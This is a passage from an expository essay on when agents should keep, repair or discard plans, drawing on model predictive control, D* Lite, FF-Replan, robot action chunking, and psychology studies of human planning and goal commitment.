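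For example, a café orders 50 litres of milk for tomorrow. If the temperature differs from the forecast by d degrees, the best order is 50 + 2d + 0.1d² litres, and the café loses e² pence if its order is off by e litres. The simple correction is to order 50 + 2d litres.

| Change in temperature | Best order | Loss with the old order | Corrected order | Loss with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
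| 1 degree warmer | 52.1 litres | 4.41p | 52 litres | 0.01p |
| 2 degrees warmer | 54.4 litres | 19.36p | 54 litres | 0.16p |
| 10 degrees warmer | 80 litres | 900p | 70 litres | 100p |
| 15 degrees colder | 42.5 litres | 56.25p | 20 litres | 506.25p |

Garcia Contreras and colleagues distinguish three cases by how much loss the agent can tolerate. If the café can accept a loss of 10p, the old order is good enough when the day is one degree warmer. At two degrees warmer, the old order loses too much but the corrected one is fine. They identify this case with Eisenhower's remark. At ten degrees warmer, even the corrected order loses too much.

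The last row of the table shows why the argument holds only for small changes. The correction is linear, so far enough from the forecast it can give a worse order than making no correction. Eisenhower was talking about emergencies, which may bring large changes. The argument also requires choices that can be adjusted gradually, and many plans don't have them. When a road closes, for example, a driver can't shift the route slightly from D towards E.

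The old plan also has a larger role in the mathematics than Eisenhower gave it. The correction starts from x̃ and uses slopes calculated there, so an agent that had discarded the plan would have nothing to correct. A plan can therefore be a valuable starting point even when it is useless as an instruction. This is closer to plan repair, or to the warm starts that engineers use in control systems, than to starting again.

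### What the saved work has to do with Eisenhower

D* Lite is better evidence for the first reading of the remark, that planning produces knowledge that remains useful when the plan no longer works. The robot at c1 lost its planned route, but 15 of the 17 distances it still needed were correct. It found the best new route with four expansions, while a robot that had never planned would have needed at least ten with the A* searches above. The knowledge that saved these expansions is also easy to identify, since it is a table of distances.

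None of these methods supports the second reading, that an agent should never commit to a plan. The D* Lite robot follows its path until the map changes. Reuse reduces the computation needed to change plans, and in Tewari's model a lower replanning cost means that an agent should replan after smaller disruptions. The agent would then reconsider more often, but it would still follow a plan in between.

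This is only partly comparable to how people benefit from planning. Matuschak's note *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* describes being better off after discarding a long plan than after improvising. It loosely connects the benefit with "chunks", familiar patterns that people store in memory as single units. A chunk might help in many situations, while D* Lite's distances apply to one goal on one map. However, D* Lite can work out which distances a change has made wrong, whereas a person who planned last month has no such list of what is out of date.

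The difference matters for Eisenhower's story about the Army's maps. Officers who practised on maps of Leavenworth may have learned skills they could use in Lorraine, but a robot's table of distances for Leavenworth would be worthless there. A robot benefits greatly from a map of the right terrain, even a rough one. In one of Stentz's simulations, a robot that assumed all the ground was easy to cross took a path with about twice the traversal cost of the best one. When it had a coarse map of the same terrain, its path's traversal cost was only 6% above the best.

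## Where planning afresh at every step works

Many industrial controllers plan again at every step, as Run-Lookahead does, and they work well. Their success is the best evidence for the second reading of Eisenhower's remark, that an agent should never commit to a plan.

Constant replanning is appealing partly because it is simple. The designer has to build a planner, but not a way to track causal links or choose which parts of an old plan to keep. Each plan starts from the latest measurement, so a surprise only changes the planner's starting point. The agent can also compensate for errors in its model without identifying them.

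### Model predictive control

Engineers call the standard version of this approach *model predictive control* (MPC). It was first used widely in the process and petrochemical industries. Cannon (2023), in *C21 Model Predictive Control*, calls it arguably the most widespread advanced control method in industry. The controller repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of N actions with the lowest predicted cost.
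3. Carry out the first action only.
4. Move the horizon one step later and start again.

Write x for the state and u for the action. At each step the controller chooses u₀, …, u_{N−1} to minimize

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_f(x_N),

where x₀ is the measured state and the model x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) predicts the later ones. The *stage cost* ℓ penalizes each step's error and effort. The *terminal cost* V_f stands for everything that happens after the horizon. The problem can also include limits, such as how far a valve can open.

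Suppose a delivery robot balances on two wheels. Its lean x, in degrees, doubles at every step unless the motors apply a correction u, so x_{i+1} = 2x_i − u_i. The stage cost is x² + u², and the horizon is two steps. A correction of 2x would bring the robot upright in one step at a cost of x² + (2x)² = 5x², so the designer uses 5x² as the terminal cost.

The robot is leaning by 8 degrees. Working backwards shows that the best last correction is 5/3 of the lean at that point, and the best first correction is 13/8 of the current lean. The plan is to correct by 13 and then by 5, which should reduce the lean to 3 degrees and then to 1. The robot corrects by 13, but a gust of wind leaves it leaning by 4 degrees instead of 3.

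| Step | Measured lean | Correction the last plan had for this step | New plan | Predicted lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | none | 13, then 5 | 3, then 1 |
| 1 | 4 (after the gust) | 5 | 6.5, then 2.5 | 1.5, then 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.44, then 0.94 | 0.56, then 0.19 |

If the robot had kept the old correction of 5 after the gust, it would have ended up leaning 3 degrees instead of 1.5.

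Replanning also helps when the model is wrong. Suppose the motors deliver only 90% of each correction, and the model doesn't account for this. If the robot plans all its corrections in advance, its lean goes from 8 degrees to 4.3, 4.2, 6.8 and 12.9, and it falls over. If it measures its lean and replans at every step, each step reduces the lean to 54% of its previous value, so the robot still rights itself. According to Cannon, this feedback from measurement is why MPC can tolerate some modelling error.

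### Why the terminal cost matters

Without the terminal cost, the same robot never gets upright. The final lean no longer counts, so the best last correction is zero, and the best first correction equals the current lean. A robot leaning by 8 degrees corrects by 8, which only holds the lean at 8. With no second correction, its plan lets the lean grow to 16 degrees by the end of the horizon. The robot then replans and does the same again, so it stays at 8 degrees even though each plan is the best two-step plan.

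A longer horizon can fix this. With three steps and no terminal cost, the robot halves its lean each time. But the designer then has to know how many steps are enough, and longer searches take more computation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) suggests instead requiring the plan to reach the target by the end of the horizon.

The terminal cost of 5x² guarantees progress. The first plan had a total cost of 272, of which the first step accounts for 8² + 13² = 233. Without the gust, the robot would now lean by 3 degrees. It could make the remaining correction of 5 and then finish with a correction of 2, for a cost of 3² + 5² + 1² + 2² = 39, which equals 272 − 233. The best new plan can't cost more than this, and it costs 38.25.

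So if the model is right and nothing disturbs the robot, the cost of the best plan falls at every step by at least the stage cost just paid. That stage cost is positive whenever the robot leans, so the lean must shrink towards zero. The same argument works for other systems if, near the target, some action u always satisfies

V_f(f(x, u)) + ℓ(x, u) ≤ V_f(x).

The controller can drop its old plan, but the proof that the controller works depends on the rest of that plan still being available.

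### The old plan as a starting point

The controller usually reuses the old plan too. Most solvers improve a first guess until they can't improve it further, and a *warm start* takes that guess from the previous solution. *OCP-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking* (2026) describes the usual method for a drone with four rotors. The controller removes the action it has just carried out, moves the others forward by one step and adds a new one at the end. Successive problems differ by only one time step, so the shifted plan is usually close to the new solution.

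*Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) takes the added action from the simple finishing rule that the stability proof uses. For the balancing robot without the gust, this gives a first guess of 5 and then 2. The best plan is 4.875 and then 1.875, so the solver only has to make small changes.

*Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) compared starting cold with starting from the previous solution over 60 control steps, each of which required solving a problem with 440 variables. The solver took a median of 13 iterations when it started cold and three when it started from the previous solution, whether or not the controller shifted that solution first.

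MPC with a warm start is therefore not replanning from scratch. The controller reconsiders the whole plan at each step and commits to only one action, but the solver starts from the old plan. If the model is linear and the costs are quadratic, as for the balancing robot, there is a single best plan, and the starting point affects only how quickly the solver finds it. With a nonlinear model, Cannon warns, a solver may stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. The old plan can then affect what the agent does. For example, if the old plan passed an obstacle on the left, a solver that starts from it will probably keep the new plan on the left.

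### Ignoring the odds and replanning after surprises

An agent that constantly measures its situation can replan whenever something goes wrong, so perhaps its planner can ignore the chance of things going wrong. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a program that works this way. To general surprise, it won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition against entries that mostly reasoned about probabilities.

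FF-Replan first removes chance from the problem. The version that won did this by keeping only the most likely outcome of each action. It passed the simplified problem to FF, a fast planner for such problems, and followed the resulting plan. When it reached a state that wasn't in the plan, it called FF again from that state. So it replans lazily, but builds each new plan from scratch.

A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, as if the agent could choose its luck. Yoon and colleagues ran it on the same 20 problems, with 30 trials of each. Adding up their results gives these numbers of successful trials:

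| Problems | Trials | Most likely outcome only | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks and delivering boxes (14 problems) | 420 | 360 | 420 |
| Problems with dead ends (3) | 90 | 10 | 23 |
| Others (3) | 90 | 44 | 89 |
| Total | 600 | 414 | 532 |

Another problem, involving travel, shows why the later version did better. Each journey ends with a step that rarely works, so the agent has to keep trying it. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each step can't find a way to complete any journey, so the winning version failed all 30 trials, while the later one succeeded in all 30.

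Yoon and colleagues also tested the later version on the nine types of problem from the 2006 competition, and it had a higher success rate than the official winner on eight of them. But its plans could be very long. On a ball-catching problem, it used an average of 588 actions in successful trials, compared with the winner's 20.

These results reflect the choice of competition problems as much as the merits of replanning. In most of the 2004 problems, a failure only meant dropping a block or driving to the wrong city, and the agent could recover. On a problem with two roads, only one of which had spare tyres, both versions reached the goal in seven of 30 trials, while one competitor succeeded in all 30. Yoon and colleagues conclude that most of the problems didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

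### The climber on the roof

*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiébaux, 2007) sets out when a planner that removes chance from a problem must do worse than one that takes chance into account. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post, explains the conditions in plain language. The problem must have several routes to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which one it takes. The problem must also have a dead end, a state from which the agent can never reach the goal. The agent must be able to make that dead end less likely while still having a chance of success.

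Their example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it takes one action but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Calling for help and then using the ladder takes two actions and always works. Thiébaux and Little also wrote this example out as a program in *Climber*.

If the planner keeps only the most likely outcome, it assumes the climb succeeds. If it treats outcomes as choices, it picks the action "climb down and survive". Either way, it chooses the one-step plan because it is shorter. The person then has only a 60% chance of surviving the climb, and replanning cannot help after a fatal fall.

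The planner can solve this problem by penalizing unlikely outcomes. An outcome with probability p gets a penalty of −log p. Surviving the climb then has a penalty of −log 0.6, or about 0.51, while both steps of the ladder plan are certain and have no penalty.

But this still compares single sequences of events. Suppose one of two equally likely neighbours will come to help, and each would raise a different ladder. Help is still certain, but each way it could happen has a probability of one half and a cost of about 0.69, so the planner would choose to climb.

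Yoon and colleagues suggested two ways to bring the odds back in while still replanning:

- In *hindsight optimization*, the agent samples many possible futures, plans for each as if it knew what would happen, and picks the most common first action. On the roof this would still go wrong. The climb succeeds in about 60% of the sampled futures, and in each of those it is the shortest plan, so it wins the vote.
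- In *policy rollout*, the agent simulates each available action many times, continuing with FF-Replan after it, and compares the results. About 40 of 100 simulated climbs would end in death and none of the calls for help would, so the agent would call. In a trial on blocks that can explode, rollout did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

### When near-equal plans keep replacing each other

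Even where every mistake can be undone, an agent that keeps replanning can waste time by switching between plans. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from a door at each end, and both doors lead to its goal. Its estimate of the queue at each door varies between zero and three steps from one reading to the next, so if it replans after its first step, it may turn back.

The left door looks clear and the right one has a short queue, so the robot takes a step to the left. The left door is now 9 steps away and the right one 11. The robot then measures a queue equivalent to three steps at the left door and none at the right, which makes the totals 12 and 11, so it turns back to the middle of the corridor. This can happen many times, so the robot may stay near the middle for a long time even though each plan is the best one according to the latest reading.

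An agent that plans all the way to the goal with exact, unchanging costs won't oscillate, because each step of a best plan brings it closer to the goal. Oscillation requires something that disrupts this progress, such as noisy estimates, a short planning horizon or a planner that makes random choices.

The usual fix is to switch only if the new plan is better by some margin. One step to the left of the middle, the right door can look better by at most one step, so a margin of two would keep this robot heading for the left door. It would still turn round if the left door locked. The margin works like the penalty for changing plans in Tewari's model, although here nobody else relies on the plan.

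A designer can also make the agent follow each plan for a minimum time, or use the old plan to break ties. Yoon and colleagues suggest that FF-Replan could detect when it is in a loop and try to break out.

Averaging the competing plans can produce a plan worse than either. If one plan passes above an obstacle and the other below it, their average may run into the obstacle.

### Robots that compute several actions at once

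Oscillation has become a practical problem for robots that run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A robot's motors typically need a new command every 20 to 50 milliseconds, but *DiscreteRTC* (2026) reports that even a speed-optimized version of one such model takes 321 milliseconds to respond. The models therefore produce a *chunk*, a sequence of perhaps 50 actions. The robot carries out some of them and then queries the model for a new chunk.

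The robot can stop and wait for each chunk of actions, but then it keeps pausing while objects move. If it computes the next chunk while still moving, the new chunk may not continue smoothly from the old one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm passing above an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that goes below it. Switching straight to the new chunk makes the arm jerk.

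*Real-time chunking* keeps part of the old plan. In the paper's illustration, each chunk has 16 actions, and the robot carries out four actions before the next chunk is ready. The method fixes the first four actions of the new chunk to match the old one. It pulls the next seven towards the old chunk, with less force the further ahead they are, and leaves the last five free. The robot still uses its latest observation, but it has to continue smoothly from what it is already doing.

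Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots doing six tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and making a bed. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay didn't reduce these robots' rate of progress, whereas robots that waited for each chunk slowed steadily as the delay grew. Averaging overlapping chunks under these delays made the arms shake violently enough to trigger a safety stop. Robots using real-time chunking also finished tasks sooner even when the pauses weren't counted, which suggests that they made fewer mistakes.

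How many actions a robot should carry out before recomputing depends on how well the chunks join. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, found that success first rises and then falls as the robot carries out more of each chunk. They explain this with a simple model. Each switch between chunks adds a loss δ, and a chunk of e actions drifts from the ideal movement by k·e·log e, where k measures how quickly its predictions go wrong. Over L actions the total is

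L·δ/e + L·k·log e,

which is lowest at e = δ/k. If a switch loses ten times as much as k, the robot should carry out ten actions at a time. Over 100 actions, the total loss is then about 330k. It would be 1,000k if the robot recomputed after every action and about 411k if it did so after every 50.

In Black and colleagues' simulations, real-time chunking always did better when the robot recomputed more often. The model also helps to explain this result, which seems to conflict with the previous one. Real-time chunking makes switching smoother, which lowers δ and so shortens the best interval.

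Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, compared several of these methods on moving objects. A robot that picked cubes from a conveyor belt and recomputed after every ten actions succeeded in 20% of trials when it waited for each chunk of actions, and in 60–75% when it computed while moving. Methods that joined chunks smoothly did better than methods that only delivered them sooner. The real-robot tests had only 15 to 20 trials per setting, so small differences are unreliable.

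Recomputing more often could also hurt performance. A copy of the model saved early in training did best when it recomputed after five actions, but a copy saved later did best after 15. The later copy barely moved at the start of each chunk of actions. If it recomputed too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so it produced the same slow start again and, in Li and colleagues' words, "never gets going". They conclude that replanning helps only when the new prediction differs from the old one, which matches Russell and Wefald's rule that a computation has no benefit unless it changes the action.

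Li and colleagues tested a method that lets a robot decide when to recompute, which it does when several sampled chunks disagree. The method never beat the best fixed interval. They point out that chunks can disagree because several movements are equally good, in which case looking again won't help. Chunks can also agree while the object is about to move away. Sampling the extra chunks also takes time.

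Wang and colleagues' AutoHorizon uses signals already inside the model to decide how many actions to carry out before replanning, so it adds almost no computation. In their tests, it outperformed carefully tuned fixed intervals, and it carried out more actions while the arm was reaching and fewer while it was grasping. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) compares the predicted consequences of several action chunks instead of the actions themselves, so harmless differences between movements need not trigger replanning.

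### When planning afresh is the better choice

Planning has to be fast enough to keep up with changes in the world. Cannon reports that solving a typical linear control problem with ten variables takes about two milliseconds, but a nonlinear problem of the same size, balancing a pendulum, took ten seconds. If the solver hasn't finished in time, a controller can be set up to use the next action from its old plan, provided it has kept that plan.

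Planning afresh at every step also requires that a short horizon be enough. In Li and colleagues' simulations, predicting about one second ahead worked best, since longer predictions went out of date. The balancing robot needs to plan only two steps ahead because a simple formula covers everything afterwards. A delivery round has no such formula, and the best first stop can depend on the last stop.

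The agent must also be able to undo its mistakes, or at least foresee the irreversible ones. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends checking again sooner before an irreversible action. That works only if the planner accounts for the danger, which FF-Replan does not.

Finally, nobody else should be relying on the old plan. Replacing a motor's next planned correction disrupts no one's preparations, but a customer may have stayed at home for a parcel. A self-driving van could use both approaches, keeping its list of stops all morning while recomputing its steering many times a second.

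## How people keep and revise plans

The designer of a self-driving van decides which parts of a plan the van keeps, but people decide this for themselves, and an observer can't see them do it. A driver who goes on to D may have compared every route or none. Much of the research on human planning therefore tries to find out what people consider before they act.

### Measuring what people consider

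Researchers usually write programs that plan in different ways, fit them to participants' choices, and see which best predicts those choices.

According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the most influential experiment of this kind is probably the *two-step task*. The participant picks one of two symbols. Each usually leads to its own second pair of symbols but occasionally to the other's pair, and a choice from that second pair may win money. Suppose the first choice leads to the other symbol's pair and the participant wins. Someone acting from habit will repeat the first choice because a reward followed it, while someone who plans will switch because the other symbol is more likely to lead to the pair that paid. People's choices show both patterns. The interpretation is disputed because an elaborate habit can produce choices that look planned, and planning with a mistaken idea of the task can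 produce choices that look habitual.

More recent work uses harder games, such as a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, which has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search. Researchers fit a model to each player that searches promising moves first, discards weak ones and sometimes leaves out a feature of the board. The results indicate that experts look further ahead and overlook less. Chess still has no such step-by-step model, but thinking times give some evidence of how players plan. In 12.5 million online games, players spent longer on positions where more thinking was worth more, as estimated with a chess program, and stronger players did this to a greater degree.

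Many ways of thinking can lead to the same choice, so Callaway, Lieder and colleagues made part of the thinking visible in *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*. Their participants chose a three-step route through a web of locations. Each location had a hidden value of −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, all equally likely. Participants could see a value only by clicking on its location, which deducted one point. There were six routes, with three choices at the first step, none at the second and two at the third.

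Clicks stand in for thinking and have a known fee, so the researchers could calculate the best possible clicking strategy. Before any clicks, every route is worth zero on average. Clicking on a first-step location reveals +5 or +10 half the time, and the participant can then take that route. If it reveals a loss, the participant can choose another route, which is still worth zero on average. The expected gain from the click is (5 + 10)/4 = 3.75 points, well above the fee.

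Callaway and colleagues analysed data from 51 people, each of whom solved 30 of these problems. The table shows how much better each strategy predicted their clicks than a model of random clicking did, by a standard measure of fit.

| Strategy | What it looks at next | Improvement over random |
|---|---|---|
| Best strategy given the fee | Whatever is worth most after paying for it | 11.5% |
| Best-first search | The route that looks best so far | 8.3% |
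| Breadth-first search | All first steps, then all second steps | 6.4% |
| Depth-first search | One route to its end, then the next | 6.2% |
| Progressive deepening | One route to its end, then back to the start | 6.2% |
| Directed cognition | The batch of clicks with the best immediate return | 1.7% |

The optimal strategy predicted people's clicks better than the alternatives, but left most of the variation unexplained. Some of that variation is unavoidable because several clicks are often equally good.

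Participants earned 6.5 points per problem, compared with 9.3 for the best strategy. They nearly always chose the best route given what they had seen, so the shortfall came from what they looked at. When they departed from the best strategy, they stopped looking too early 28% of the time, stopped too late only 6% of the time, and otherwise clicked on the wrong location.

One of these mistakes was a preference for checking locations in the order participants would visit them. Suppose the first click reveals +10. The next location on that route isn't worth checking yet, because even a −10 there would leave the route no worse than the others. But the route then forks, and checking one of the two final locations gains 3.75 points on average, since the participant can take the other if that one shows a loss. The best strategy is therefore to skip to a final location. After a large gain on the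 first click, participants did this 29% of the time and checked the next location 52% of the time.

Stopping early may be less of a mistake than it seems. The calculation includes only the fee, but people also have to remember the values and add them up. If the calculation included that effort, the best strategy would stop sooner too.

### Planning only part of the way

People also save effort by leaving out parts of the problem. In an experiment by Huys, Eshel and colleagues (*Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, 2012), participants chose sequences of moves that gained or lost points, and the best sequence could begin with a large loss. People tended to prune a sequence, or stop considering it, as soon as they came to such a loss. If one sequence loses 100 points and then gains 140, and another loses 20 and then gains 20, someone who prunes at the large loss takes the second and ends up 40 points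 worse off. People kept pruning even when it was badly counterproductive, and those with more symptoms of low mood, though not clinically ill, pruned more.

*Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* found that people also ignore unlikely outcomes. Some actions in its three-step task had one likely outcome and two unlikely ones. Taking such an action at every step creates 27 possible sequences of outcomes, but someone who considers only the likeliest outcome each time has just one sequence to evaluate. That sequence happens 73% of the time if the likeliest outcome at each step has a 90% chance, but only 12.5% of the time if it has a 50% chance, which makes the shortcut much riskier. FF-Replan took the same shortcut, which is also risky when an unlikely outcome is fatal.

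A person can also look ahead only a few steps and then rely on a stored impression of how well things usually go from there. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) describes planning that combines limited search with habit in this way. The stored impression serves the same purpose as the terminal cost in the balancing robot's controller.

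People also reuse pieces of old plans. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) found that people break a long sequence at subgoals and come to favour their own series of moves for reaching each one. Different people reused different pieces, depending on their early experience of the task. A commentary, *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (Daniel, 2015), compares this to getting around London, where someone who is often at Victoria station may be tempted to use the Circle line. With two options at each of six steps, there are 64 sequences to compare, but two separate three-step pieces have only eight each. The participants' way of dividing the task was close to the best available, since it saved as much computation as possible while still letting them find the best option.

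Reusing pieces like these avoids much of the matching problem that slowed down computer libraries of plans, because a person who has reached Victoria already knows which stored piece starts there.

Leaving later steps open also saves effort. *Optimal planning to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of leaving home for the airport. The traveller has to decide when to call a car, but can wait until after security to find out whether the gate is to the left or the right. Ho and colleagues measure the planning required for a partial plan by how far the plan departs from choosing at random, in bits. At a junction with four exits, leaving the choice open takes zero bits, narrowing it to two exits takes one, and settling on one exit takes two. Fixing every turn at five such junctions takes ten bits, while fixing only the first takes two.

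They tested this by having 40 people move across a grid to a goal while avoiding penalty squares, which lost them points. There were 227 shortest safe paths from one corner but only 27 from another, so people starting from the second corner had to settle more of the route before moving. These people took longer to make their first move. The grid was the same in both cases, so visual clutter can't explain the delay, but people may have been more careful next to the penalty squares.

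*Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* describes how an agent can plan routes on a larger scale by grouping neighbouring places into regions, planning a route between regions, and working out the path through each region only on reaching it. This resembles the partial plans in Bratman's theory of intention, so what looks like replanning may often be people filling in a plan they had left incomplete.

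### Staying with a chosen goal

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, tested whether people keep a goal after the reason for choosing it has gone. Fifty students moved a hungry character across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants in as few steps as possible. The researchers told the students that a random drift would sometimes push the character into a nearby square.

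In the tenth and last round, the drift was planned instead of random. It came at the first step that took the character towards one restaurant and away from the other, and it pushed the character the opposite way. If both restaurants had been eight steps away, the chosen one was now nine away and the other seven. Even so, 35 of the 50 students went on to the restaurant they had first headed for.

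On the same task, Cheng and colleagues ran a model that chooses each move by the expected reward from its current position, regardless of what it was doing before. It uses a policy computed in advance, so it doesn't replan, but it behaves much like Run-Lookahead with a reliable planner. In 50 runs, it never stayed with the original restaurant.

People also committed to one option when nothing had gone wrong. In another experiment, the character came to a crossroads with two equally short paths, one leading to a single restaurant and the other keeping two restaurants within reach. When the crossroads was four steps from the start, people took the path to a single restaurant 86% of the time, or 64% in an online version. When people in the online version met the crossroads immediately, they took that path only 34% of the time, so they seemed to prefer keeping their options open until they had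 made up their minds.

Walking two extra steps is a mistake by the standard of the task, but it's less clear that the habit of continuing toward the original restaurant is a mistake. In the nine earlier rounds, random drift left that restaurant farther away than the other in only 14 of 450 cases, so someone who ignored every drift would have lost very little. The researchers then arranged a case where the habit failed.

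Saving mental effort doesn't explain this habit well in this task, because comparing two distances on an open grid is easy. In a further experiment, a new destination appeared each time the character reached an old one. People took about 50 milliseconds longer to set off for the new destination than for one they had already seen, which is probably less time than two extra key presses take. Cheng and colleagues also describe a study by Chu and Schulz (2022) in which adults and young children chose which of two kittens to help. They tended to stay with their choice after it became the more demanding one, although there was almost nothing to work out.

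If people keep goals to save computation, they should be less willing to abandon them when replanning is harder. Cheng and colleagues left testing this prediction to future work.

Other people's presence matters too. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, repeated the restaurant task with 50 people in each condition:

| Who else was there | Stayed with the original restaurant |
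|---|---|
| Nobody | 56% |
| Someone reading a book in the same room | 86% |
| A computer player that participants took for a person | 88% |
| Another participant, on the same grid | 92% |

Having someone in the room reading a book doesn't make the distances harder to compare, so saved effort can't explain the difference. People with a reader in the room did as well as people alone in the first nine rounds, which makes distraction a less likely explanation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people learn to keep commitments because it makes them predictable to others, and that the habit carries over to tasks where nobody relies on them. The experiment fits this idea but wasn't designed to show where the habit came from.

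Persistence can also do harm. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), people filled nets with one kind of seafood at a time and earned a reward only for a full net. The amounts on offer kept changing, and switching to another kind emptied the net. Continuing often made sense, since a nearly full net would soon bring a reward. But people continued more often than a near-optimal model that took this into account, and the bias grew as the net filled.

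Attention seems to be part of the reason. Between choices, participants had to remember where pictures of the different seafoods had appeared, and they were more accurate for the kind they were collecting. Those with the largest memory advantage also persisted most. As the net filled, participants' choices were influenced less by better offers of other seafood and by drops in the supply of the kind they were collecting, but the influence of better offers faded faster. People pursuing a goal may therefore notice when their plan is failing but miss a better one, much like an agent running the lazy loop.

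Holton and colleagues also tested 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, were less committed to their current goal and scored better as a result. This is good evidence that healthy people persisted too much for that task, though the score doesn't account for mental effort. PsyPost's *Scientists reveal a widespread but previously unidentified psychological phenomenon* reports a related reluctance to retrace one's steps, even when doing so is quicker, in four experiments with more than 2,500 American adults.

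Overall, the results suggest that sticking to a plan is a generally useful habit that people apply too widely. It keeps them from dithering between equal options, as the robot in the corridor did, and makes them easier to work with. The evidence that it also saves them much thinking is weaker than one might expect from Bratman's theory.

### Planning out of order

Laboratory tasks usually give people one goal and a small map. In *A Cognitive Model of Planning* (1979), Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth gave people a task closer to ordinary life, planning a day of errands in an imaginary town with more to do than time allowed, and asked them to think aloud as they planned.

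The people in this study moved back and forth between the outline of the day and its details, whereas a hierarchical planner would settle the outline first. Someone might pick out the most important errands, then notice that two shops were next to each other, plan a short trip to both, and reorganize the whole day around that trip. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth called this *opportunistic planning*.

Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth's model has many small "specialists", each of which proposes a decision when a particular situation arises. One might propose an order for the errands and another a shortcut. All of them read and write on a shared record, called a *blackboard*, so a detail can change the outline as easily as the reverse. They also ran the model as a computer simulation.

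On this account, people revise their plans before they begin to act. The account also weakens the contrast between repairing a plan and replanning, since the planner is always changing a partial plan. The evidence is limited, because people who think aloud may leave out much of their thinking or describe it wrongly. The model is also flexible enough to fit many different records, including those of people who do work from the outline down.

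### Plans as resources

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a more radical criticism in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerized help system. The system had a plan for each copying job and used it to interpret what the users did. But it could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. It couldn't detect their discussions of what had gone wrong, so it could treat an attempt to fix a problem as the next step in the job.

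Suchman argued that people act by responding to the circumstances they find, and that a plan is one of the resources they use. In her view, a plan helps them prepare beforehand and explain afterwards what they did. She argued that the designers had misunderstood this by treating a plan as something that produces action, as a program produces a computer's output.

Her best-known example is a canoeist about to go down rapids. The canoeist may study the water and plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut across to the right. Once in the current, the canoeist drops the plan and relies on skill. The plan is still useful because it helps put the canoe in a good position for using that skill.

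Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied for cognitive science in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993). They argued that theories of planning had never required a plan to specify every movement. A system that represents its goals and surroundings internally can still watch what happens and adjust, and several working robots and programs did so. On their view, the canoeist is still planning when starting with a rough plan, filling it in using perception and practised skills, and changing it when the water changes unexpectedly. Suchman answered in the same journal that she had not denied that people make plans or represent the world. She was asking how plans relate to what people actually do.

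Much of the disagreement disappears if a plan can be partial. Suchman's criticism applies to a program that carries out a list of actions without checking the world, and to a help system designed on the assumption that its users do the same. It applies less to Run-Lazy-Lookahead, which checks its plan against the world before each action, and even less to Bratman's partial plans.

The restaurant experiments suggest that people can stay committed to a plan's goal while freely changing the route. After the drift, the students couldn't follow exactly the same path, and they easily found a new one. Most still kept their original destination, even though the new circumstances favoured the other. Suchman describes plans as resources that people use or ignore as the situation requires. That largely fits how these students treated the route, but they were more committed to the goal. However, moving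 a character on a screen is very different from the skilled work she studied.

### What an abandoned plan leaves behind

Suchman's canoeist is much like Eisenhower's general, who discards the plan but is still better off for having made it. But the canoeist is an illustration, and Suchman didn't measure how canoeists do without a plan.

There is little direct evidence on this point. Many studies show that planning helps people reach their goals, but they mostly concern plans that people keep. In one that Cheng and colleagues describe, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked people in early December which projects they wanted to finish over Christmas. Those who made more detailed plans finished more of their projects. The study doesn't show what would have happened if something had made the plans useless.

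There is better evidence for ways in which planning could help with later decisions. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe research suggesting that people simulate future events during rest as well as when making a choice. They also discuss models in which these simulations train habits as real events would. If people work this way, someone who has thought through a detour will think of it more readily later, even if the original route is gone. In Edward Tolman's experiments, rats that had explored a maze freely could later use what they had learned to reach a goal. They had no plan to abandon, but their knowledge of the maze wasn't tied to one route.

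The reused sequences in the experiments by Huys and colleagues also outlasted the plans they came from. However, the participants had carried out those sequences, so practice rather than planning may have made them useful.

A plan that worked on earlier problems can also keep people from using a simpler one. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Abraham Luchins (1942) gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars. To get 100 units from jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, they could fill the largest, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several puzzles that could be solved this way, many people kept using the same method when a much simpler one would do. To get 20 units from jars that hold 23, 49 and 3, for example, they still started with the largest, though they could have filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3.

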